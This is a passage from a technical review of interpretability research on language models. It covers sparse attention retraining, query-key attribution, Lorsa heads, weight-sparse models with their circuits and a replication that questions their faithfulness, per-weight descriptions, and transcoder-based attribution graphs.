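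The third task, which is closer to a safety problem, tests gender bias in Llama-3-8B with sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", where "she" must be the doctor. The model gave the stereotyped answer ("nurse") on 64.8% of such prompts, and the researchers looked for a circuit using only those where it did so. Yet small circuits often gave the correct answer, and the bias appeared only as the circuits grew. This effect was stronger when the method distinguished between positions. Anyone who examined only a small circuit would have concluded that the model handled these sentences well. Small circuits could be misleading about refusal too, where the tokens of the harmful request and the tokens just before the reply may have different roles.

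### Retraining a model to use fewer links

The methods above search a model's many links between tokens for the important ones. Draye and colleagues instead retrain the model so that few links remain.

An ordinary head gives every available token at least a tiny weight, because the exponential in the formula for $a_{ij}$ is never zero. A penalty on the weights would make many of them smaller, but some information would still get through. Draye and colleagues therefore add a gate to each link, which is either open or closed:

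$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the match between query and key into the probability that a gate opens. A match of 3 opens the gate 95% of the time, and a match of −5 opens it about 0.7% of the time. Closing a gate doesn't change the weights on the other links, so a head can close every gate and add nothing. Because the gates depend on the text, a head can use three links in one sentence and none in the next. The more common approach of keeping a fixed number of links for every token doesn't allow this.

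The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open links, and training makes it as small as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss $L$ at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L\le\tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open links in layer $\ell$. In practice the training objective is

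$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\Big[\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell|+\lambda\,(L-\tau)\Big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts automatically during training. While the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and training concentrates on closing links. If the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ grows and training goes back to improving predictions. The researchers therefore don't have to guess a suitable penalty, and the adjustment also let the model recover from a sudden jump in loss during the OLMo run.

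The researchers set the targets slightly above the original losses. As a result, the retrained GPT-2 typically gives the right next token about 2% less probability than before, and the retrained OLMo-7B about 4% less. Training took a week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo on a single GPU. For OLMo, they trained only small add-on matrices, not the original weights.

In the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, an ordinary head has 2,080 links, counting the link from each token to itself. The retrained heads had 0.22% of their links active, which is fewer than ten per head on average.

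Part of the explanation may be that many of the original links did very little. An ordinary attention head has to distribute 100% of its attention even when there is no useful information to move, and in GPT-2's later layers much of that attention goes to the marker at the start of the text. In the retrained model, attention to that marker drops to roughly zero from layer 5 onwards.

The retrained models also had smaller circuits. For the letter-copying prompt, 9 heads were enough to reproduce 90% of the retrained GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 heads in the original. At the same threshold, the retrained models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges on four other tasks: the indirect object and year tasks for GPT-2, and a longer indirect object task and a task of filling in Python documentation for OLMo.

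The figure of 97 is less impressive than it looks because a closed link can't be part of any circuit. A model with several hundred times fewer active links is therefore almost certain to have circuits with fewer links. The reduction in heads is smaller but more informative. The main results use a separate circuit for each prompt, although choosing one circuit per task gave broadly similar results. For each model, the researchers tried both zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

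To study how attention connects features, Draye and colleagues also trained transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and built attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to later features and to the output on one prompt. Attention has to carry any influence between features at different tokens, and it does so through key–query pairs, each of which is one head's link between two positions. Across ten graphs, the retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution.

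For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the influence that the features for "large" had on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Computing one graph also took several minutes instead of several hours, because closed links have an attribution of exactly zero and can be skipped.

These results are good evidence that GPT-2 and OLMo can do without nearly all of their attention links after retraining, but they are not evidence that the original models computed sparsely all along. If retraining had only removed idle links, the remaining links should be among the original model's strongest, but most aren't. In the retrained GPT-2, 5–10% of links were among the strongest links of the same head in the original, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The two models had more overlap in which heads mattered most for the indirect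 object and year tasks, about 40–50%. So the retrained model still uses some of the same heads, but it mostly connects tokens in new ways.

Draye and colleagues accept this and say that the method is meant to reorganise the computation. But this limits how an auditor could use it. An auditor can't find out why a deployed model refused a request by retraining a copy and studying the copy. The developer would have to deploy the retrained version, which is why Barez and colleagues list the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation.

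There is also little evidence yet about models that people would deploy. GPT-2 and the version of OLMo in these experiments are not chat models trained to refuse, and some rare behaviour could change a lot even if average loss changes little. In a more encouraging preliminary test with Llama 3.2 1B, using texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links and found a fact hidden in the text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a densely connected version that had the same further training.

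### Explaining why a head looks where it does

Knowing that an attention head moved information from one token to another doesn't explain why it attended there. Most attribution graphs can't explain this either, because they treat the attention weights as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An ordinary attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. This shows that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not how it picked out that word.

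Their method, query-key attribution, breaks down the attention score. We write the residual stream at the query position as a sum of features $f_a$ with strengths $x_a$, and at the key position as a sum of features $g_b$ with strengths $y_b$. If $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices, then, leaving out the scaling factor,

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}x_a\,y_b\,\big(f_a^\top W_{QK}\,g_b\big)+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

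Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the token the head attends from and one at the token it attends to. Sorting the terms by value shows which pairs increased the head's attention to that token and which reduced it.

For the first mention of Sally, the method found the equivalent of a previous-token head. Heads at "Sally" attended to "Aunt" because a feature for first names matched a feature for titles that come before a name. They then recorded at "Sally" that it was an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The model therefore uses the two steps from the letter example, but it finds the earlier token by meaning as well as by exact match.

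To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys at "Sally", but only in the heads that carried most of the connection. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. This is good evidence that the feature guides the heads' attention. But the intervention involved roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, which is a lot for one repeated name. This seems to be partly because later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

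The method also has to work out which heads carried each connection. Between features many layers apart, this is a huge calculation. If a model has 12 heads per layer, information crossing ten layers can go through any head or skip past them all at each layer, which gives $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using sparse autoencoders to describe the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. A head's share of an edge is then

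$$x_s\,x_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\,a_h(s,t),$$

where $x_s$ and $x_t$ are the strengths of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $a_h(s,t)$ is its attention weight between the two positions. The drawback is that the edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may describe only the one prompt.

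In some cases, the choice of head is the whole explanation. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features at "banana" feed into both judgements, but the answers differ because of the heads that carry those features, not the features themselves, so a graph without heads would miss the difference. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", and scaling up the output of a single head could also flip it. The same two groups also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

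Query-key attribution explains an attention score, but the weight a token receives also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of every other name, and for now such effects have to be found by hand. The method also leaves part of each score unexplained in the error terms. In a multiple-choice example, those errors prevented the researchers from tracing how Haiku had recognised the correct option. All the results come from a handful of prompts, and the researchers did not measure how often the method gives a usable explanation.

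*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares queries with keys into a few parts that a person can interpret. The head attends strongly to a token when the query and key line up in one of those parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features at different positions into readable rules about which text patterns make an output feature more or less likely. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool to help researchers see what an attention head does beyond a single prompt.

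### Replacing heads with smaller units

Attention heads may not be sensible units of analysis, although all of this assumes they are. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that attention has its own form of superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and several heads share one job. They cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which researchers found no interpretation for more than 90% of the heads.

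Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) is a replacement for an attention layer, trained to produce the same output from the same input. It has far more heads than the original, but each one can write in only one direction of the residual stream, and only a few are active at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads in a layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace 32, with 128 active. A Lorsa head's output at a token is a single number, which makes it easy to split into contributions from the tokens the head attended to.

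The Lorsa heads include narrower versions of several known heads, such as an induction head that works only for the word "you". In the original Pythia model, two heads split that job almost equally, and both also do induction for other words. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads do work that several original heads share.

The clearest example comes from arithmetic in Llama. When the model reads "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other heads do the same for 62.

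Lorsa heads are about as easy to interpret as ordinary sparse-autoencoder features. He and colleagues compared the two in 24 tests across the layers of Pythia, using a language model to judge how well a short description fitted each unit. Lorsa did better in 6 tests, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. Unlike the autoencoder features, Lorsa heads also show which earlier tokens the information came from.

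Lorsa is less useful for explaining why a head attends to particular tokens. When He and colleagues gave the Lorsa heads smaller queries and keys, the heads imitated the original attention layer much less accurately. They therefore kept the queries and keys at full size and had groups of heads share them, so the 6,000 Lorsa heads for a Pythia layer have only 96 distinct sets. Most Lorsa heads are also inactive, which wastes much of the computation, and each replacement covers only one layer, so it can't capture a function that the model spreads over several. In early attempts, the researchers failed to find Lorsa heads in different layers that work together through queries and keys, as the previous-token head and the induction head do. Those two heads form one of the best-understood circuits in language models, and until Lorsa can recover it, researchers have little reason to trust Lorsa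 to find circuits they don't already know.

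## Models trained with mostly zero weights

Draye and colleagues removed most of the links between tokens but left the weight matrices dense. Gao and colleagues train a model from scratch with nearly all of its weights at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and then look for circuits in it. Some of these circuits are small enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. But a later replication showed that the extraction step can also produce circuits the model doesn't use.

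### Training with few connections

The models are small transformers, most with eight layers, trained on Python code that larger OpenAI models wrote. Training is standard except that, after each update, the method keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights 0.31, −0.52, 0.04 and 0.09 gives 0.31, −0.52, 0 and 0. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so they can become nonzero again if a later update makes them large enough.

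The model starts out dense. The share of nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Models are trained this way because of how neurons use the residual stream, a vector whose entries are called channels. In an ordinary model, every neuron reads from and writes to all the channels, so training can spread a concept over hundreds of them without needing extra connections. A neuron with only a handful of connections would miss most of such a concept. Sparse training therefore favours models that keep each concept in one channel or a few.

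Gao and colleagues also add one dense part, a lookup table that adjusts the prediction using only the latest token. The table is easy to understand, and it stores which tokens often follow each other so that the sparse weights don't have to.

### Pruning to the smallest circuit

To measure how simple the models' circuits are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One is the quotation-mark task described earlier. In another, the model has to continue a variable name with `.add` if the variable holds a set and with `+=` if it holds a string.

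The nodes include single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each edge is one nonzero weight, so a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

The search learns a mask over nodes. A number $\tau_i$ decides whether node $i$ keeps its activation $x_i$ or takes its average value $\bar x_i$ over general Python code:

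$$x_i\;\to\;m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\tau_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}+c\,k,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes kept, and $c$ sets how much each node costs. Since $m_i$ jumps from 0 to 1, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position, which means that the circuit belongs to the task and not to one prompt.

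Finally, the researchers look for the smallest $k$ at which the loss is 0.15. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%, since $e^{-0.15}\approx0.86$. A model that split its probability evenly between the two options would have a loss of 0.69.

The researchers tune the settings over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. They also rescale the pruned model's logits before measuring its loss, but acknowledge it is unclear whether this is justified.

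At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted Python code equally well.

### What sparsity costs

Zeroing more weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. The wider model has more possible positions for those weights, and each neuron has fewer of them.

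Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Both findings suggest that it may be difficult to get equally clean circuits from a much more capable model.

The other obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation, both to train and to run, than a dense model of similar ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from circuitry that multiplies solid blocks of numbers, and this circuitry can't skip zeros scattered through a matrix. On Nvidia's H100, the rest of the chip is about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues expect that even purpose-built hardware could not close the gap, because it would have to route each weight separately.

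The team therefore doesn't propose building frontier models this way. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about the work, describes the need to train a new model as a drawback that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. Draye et al. and Senthil Kumar avoid this drawback by retraining finished models.

Gao and colleagues write that their longer-term aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which might teach researchers what to look for in larger models. In a comment on their announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

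### The quotation-mark circuit

The two neurons and two channels in that question come from the circuit for closing a string. When the model reads `print("hello`, the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, `("`. The circuit then works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is active at both `("` and `('`, so it detects that a string has opened. A second neuron is positive at `("` and negative at `('`, so it records which kind of mark opened it.
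2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. Its query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head attends to wherever the key is large, which is the opening quotation mark. It copies the positive or negative value from there, and the sign determines which closing mark gets the higher logit.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It has more nodes than the description suggests because each read from or write to a residual channel counts as a node. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so 32 of them play no part in closing strings on this task. A person can check 41 edges, but could not realistically check every connection of a neuron that has thousands.

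Gao and colleagues also found that, in general Python code, one node that the attention head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was unusually clear, and some others in the circuit have less consistent meanings.

### The bracket-counting circuit

The second circuit decides whether to end a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. A natural way to do this would be to add one for every opening bracket and subtract one for every closing bracket. The model does something cruder:

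1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which mark the token as a bracket.
2. An attention head with a query close to zero spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Its value is high only at opening brackets, so its output is roughly the share of tokens that are opening brackets. It writes this to another channel as an estimate of nesting depth.
3. A second head uses the estimate as its query. The head has an attention sink, a learned term that absorbs its attention when no token matches strongly enough. If the estimate is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink. If it is high, the head attends to real tokens and raises the logit for `]]`.

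The average falls as the text gets longer without new brackets. In a made-up example, a flat list with 1 opening bracket among 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with 2 has an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens with no new brackets, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a flat one.

Gao and colleagues found that on long nested lists, the full, unablated model wrongly predicted a single bracket, and the errors closely followed the fall in the depth channel. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting a code comment with unclosed brackets before a flat list, which made the model close the list twice.

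Successful predictions like these support a circuit more strongly than a good faithfulness score does. Pruning had not used such prompts, and a circuit that the model didn't use would probably not have predicted the model's mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use the same averaging method, although other ways of estimating depth could fail there too.

The drawing of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers simplified it by removing some redundant parts by hand and scaling up two activations to compensate. The 6 channels in their account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have 1,217 more. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

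The researchers only partly worked out a third circuit, which tracks whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses the copied name to find that token and copies the type forward. This resembles an induction head, with a variable name in place of a repeated letter.

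The variable task also shows why Gao and colleagues don't use counterfactual ablation. In the version with many different variable names, both prompts in a pair use the same name, so a search using this method could omit the attention head that copies the name.

Each of these explanations took one researcher about a day. The team picked the three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and nobody has explained the circuits for the other 17 tasks in the same detail. Gao and colleagues released the models and their pruned circuits, and Neuronpedia has an online viewer for one of the models.

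### Bridges to ordinary models

Everything so far concerns models that nobody would deploy. To learn something about an ordinary dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model to copy its computation layer by layer. Before every attention and MLP step, they place a bridge between the two models. A bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's residual stream $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which converts the sparse stream $h_i^s$ back. One part of the training objective makes these translations accurate:

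$$\sum_i \Big[\text{error}\big(f_i(h^d_i),\,h^s_i\big)+\text{error}\big(g_i(h^s_i),\,h^d_i\big)\Big].$$

Even when the translation is accurate, the two models could use the same information at a layer differently, so the training also includes hybrid runs. In some, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model computes the remaining layers. In others, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. The objective penalises any difference between the hybrid's output and the dense model's own. Each hybrid run switches models only once, because training on every possible mixture of layers would take too much compute.

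The researchers tried this on a four-layer dense model in two tests. In the first, they found a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. They took a prompt with a double quote, calculated how the channel's value would differ if the quote were single, and used the bridge to convert that difference into a change in the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

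The second test used the rule that `while True` is followed by a colon but `return True` is followed by a new line. A channel in a second sparse model tracks whether the current line began with a word such as `if` or `while`. Changing that channel on a `return True` line and translating the change to the dense model made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

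The tests show that the bridges can find directions in the dense model that carry the right information. They give much less evidence about whether the dense model computes that information the way the sparse one does, because a researcher can often steer a model along a direction without knowing anything about the circuit behind it. The researchers also chose both channels by hand.

Bridges nevertheless have the clearest use in safety of anything in this work. Gao and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, training a bridged sparse model only on text relevant to one important behaviour, such as refusal or deception. This would take less compute than covering everything a frontier model does.

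### Circuits the model doesn't use

The most serious challenge to these results comes from a replication that Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, carried out in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple English stories, and pruned them on three tasks:

- choosing the pronoun in "when leo ran to the beach, he"
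- choosing the pronoun in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", a simplified form of indirect object identification
- deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. Drori then checked whether they accurately described how the models worked, and in several cases they didn't.

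In the simplest check, Drori turned the pronoun task into a nonsense task where the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for similar performance. The larger size is some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still small, and a researcher who saw only the circuit and its score could easily have believed that the model had learned the rule.

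Pruning can also remove part of a real mechanism. In the pronoun task, one of the original model's heads attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of that head's queries or keys, so the head spread its attention evenly over the text. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only values that are large at names and close to zero everywhere else. Someone studying only the circuit would therefore not learn that the original model has to find the name first.

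Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and original models, so labelling them from the pruned model alone would have misdescribed the original. One node was negative at female names in the pruned model but positive at male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question.

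Drori's last test resembles the long-list experiment but had the opposite result. In the simplified indirect object task, the prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore get the answer right either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the second rule.

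Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, so they evidently followed the second rule. Anyone who used one of these circuits to predict the model's behaviour would have wrongly expected it to fail in such cases, and a different random start could have led to the opposite prediction.

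### Why pruning can mislead

Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which the formula for the residual stream at the start of this report left out. Before each attention or MLP step, and again before the final logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Ablating most nodes makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions have a larger effect.

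If the residual stream in the full model has size 100 and many nodes together contribute 10 units towards the right answer, their contribution after normalisation is 0.1. Pruning might keep nodes that contribute only 1 unit in total but shrink the whole stream to size 5, which would raise the normalised contribution to 0.2. The circuit would then favour the right answer twice as strongly as the full model, although it contains only a tenth of the original signal.

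Drori tested this by recording the normalisation factors in the original model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, but they weren't reliably more faithful. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the new circuits did better in one sparse model and worse in a narrower one. Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so either result could partly reflect a lucky or unlucky choice of settings.

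Ablated components can also distort each other's effects, and those effects can happen to cancel out, so a search for small circuits can succeed for the wrong reason.

Gao and colleagues argued that ablation was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a model into unusual internal states should harm its performance far more often than help it. That argument is reasonable for an ablation chosen at random, but pruning tries a huge number of combinations and keeps the ones that help.

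It is less clear how far the problem affects their own circuits. Drori ablated nodes by setting them to zero, because that usually gave smaller circuits than using averages, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes instead of about 10. This surprised a commenter on the post, whose own experiments had generally given larger circuits with zero ablation. The commenter still agreed that the examples of nodes and attention patterns changing their behaviour were very clear.

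The quotation-mark and bracket circuits also have support beyond their pruning scores. The bracket circuit predicted new errors in the full model, which many of Drori's circuits could not have done. The 16-fold figure lacks such support because it averages over many circuits that nobody has checked by hand. Pruning might also find misleadingly small circuits more easily in one kind of model than in the other. Drori recommends repeating the comparison with a more faithful pruning method.

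Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that checks an explanation by swapping activations. If the explanation treats two activations of a node as equivalent, swapping them shouldn't affect the result. If it treats a node as irrelevant, setting the node to any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average, shouldn't affect the result either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass. Drori thinks the test may be too strict, so the field still lacks an agreed standard.

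Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says the replication's results are weak evidence about whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. A sparse model may well have simple circuits that a better search would find.

### Interpreting one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) take a single nonzero weight from an MLP and try to describe when it matters. They do not prune the model or search for the circuit behind a chosen task.

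They first set the weight to zero and record the tokens at which the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a guess, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters, and then do the reverse:

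$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

$L_0$ is the original model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ is its loss without the weight, $L_f$ is its loss with the weight active only where the function says it matters, and $L_{\neg f}$ is its loss with the weight active only elsewhere. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0.

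For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units, restoring it only at the chosen tokens might leave the loss 2 units above its original value, and restoring it only at the other tokens might leave it 9 units above. Recovery is then 0.8 and the inverse is 0.1. The score is the lower of the recovery and one minus the inverse, so here it is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. The function also must not choose more than half of all tokens, because a function that chose every token would get a perfect score.

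They then tested each description on text that the language model had not seen. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

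To pass the strict test, a weight's average score must be clearly high enough, not just high on one sample by luck. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract of the study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those numbers match the single-sample test, so the later, lower figures are safer to quote.

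The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. Weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to have a description that passed the strict test. Pruning can't explain this difference, because the rest of the model runs normally while the researchers test a weight. The exact percentages are less reliable, since they varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

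The method also showed that one neuron can perform several narrower functions. In the Python model, a neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which respond to numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits.

Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. Some of them may have a clear role that the method can't express. Nearly all the successful descriptions refer to one token or its immediate neighbours, and none captures something like whether a token is inside an open string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their functions also can't describe meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. A weight that helped a model recognise a dangerous request, however it was worded, would probably lack a reliable description too.

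## Attribution graphs built from features

Researchers can also trace the computation of an ordinary dense model without changing its weights. They train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to read than neurons, then build an attribution graph, which maps how those features affect each other and the output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published the version that Neuronpedia and other public tools now use. They tested it on two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model with 18 layers.

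### Transcoders

A transcoder reads the residual stream just before an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Between its input and output is a very wide layer of features:

$$a=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the list of feature activations and $\hat y$ is the prediction. Each feature has an encoder (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines what the feature responds to, and a decoder (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which determines what the feature writes. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below the feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

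If $y$ is the MLP's real output, training minimises

$$\|\hat y-y\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i\big).$$

The first term makes the prediction accurate, and the second adds a penalty for every active feature. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong activation adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and usually a worse prediction.

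A sparse autoencoder also produces features, but it describes the activations at one place in the model, so the MLP's nonlinear step still lies between the features before it and those after it. A transcoder replaces that step, which makes it possible to calculate a simple weight between two features.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 of which were active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

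### Features that write to one layer or to many

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, so a model needs one for every layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature still reads from one layer but has a separate decoder for that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ then adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

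Cross-layer transcoders are useful because models often represent the same information at several layers. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so information written early becomes relatively faint unless later layers amplify it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoder graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. In one cross-layer graph for an analogy about capitals, the average path from a token to the output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

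The shorter graph isn't necessarily more accurate. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version shows none of this. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is simpler than the mechanism it describes.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that in two publicly available cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less similar it tended to be to any neuron in the original model (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

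Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 chip for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-parameter one.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing every MLP's output with its transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers left out any where the original was more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the paper's own prompts. Agreement measured with one model and set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to agreement with another.

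A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which applies to only one prompt, by making two changes:

1. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Each of these corrections is an error node.
2. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model.

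The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoders are, because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss. An error node can affect later features, but it has no incoming edges, so the graph can't show where its contribution came from.

### Calculating the edges

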